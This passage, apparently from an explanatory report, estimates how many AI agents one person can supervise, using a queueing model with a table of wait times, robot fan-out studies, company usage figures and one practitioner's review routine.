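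Suppose each agent works for 50 minutes on average and then stops until the person has dealt with it. If a working agent is equally likely to stop at any moment, and the person is equally likely to finish an inspection at any moment, a standard queueing model gives the following results.

| Agents | Average look | Average wait before the look | Agents working at any moment | Share of the person's time |
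|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 minutes | 3 minutes | 5.2 | 52% |
| 6 | 8 minutes | 9 minutes | 4.5 | 72% |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 11 minutes | 8.4 | 84% |
| 11 | 8 minutes | 33 minutes | 6.1 | 97% |

If each inspection takes eight minutes, going from six agents to 11 adds fewer than two working agents and raises the average wait from nine minutes to 33. If an agent kept working while an alert about a serious error waited that long, the delay would add 33 minutes of rework.

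The person can shorten the queue by letting agents work on other parts of their tasks while they wait for an answer, or by dealing with the most urgent agent first. Giving the agents related tasks also helps, because the person has less to recall at each switch. But many agents on one task may get in each other's way. When Olsen and Wood started all the robots in one corner of a maze, the robots interfered with each other and fan-out was low. Agents editing the same files could have similar trouble.

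### Evidence from people who run AI agents

There is little direct evidence from 2025 and 2026 on how many AI agents one person can supervise. Controlled experiments that vary the number of agents and count the errors people miss seem to be lacking, so estimates rely mostly on research with robots.

Fan-out measures how many agents a person can keep busy, which may be far more than the number whose errors they can catch. Olsen and Wood counted a robot as active if it was moving, which worked because their moving robots were always getting closer to their goals. An AI agent can be busy for hours while building on a mistake. The participants in the races also had no other work to do.

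Robot research could underestimate how many agents one person can supervise. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, notes that the older models cover only one-to-one interactions. But a person who supervises ten AI agents with the same instructions can correct all of them with one message. One agent could also summarize the work of the other nine, though the person would then depend on the accuracy of that summary.

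Usage figures from AI companies are hard to interpret. If a workday is eight hours, OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday could mean that each person had about three agents working eight hours a day, or one agent running day and night. The average also doesn't show how the agents were divided among the researchers, or how much of the work anyone inspected.

Holloran's reviews of eight software projects give a clearer picture of one person's routine. The reviews happen at planned times between the agents' sessions, so there is no queue of questions and alerts arriving at random. But Holloran is one experienced user who chose the projects, and an account like this can't show how many errors the reviews missed.
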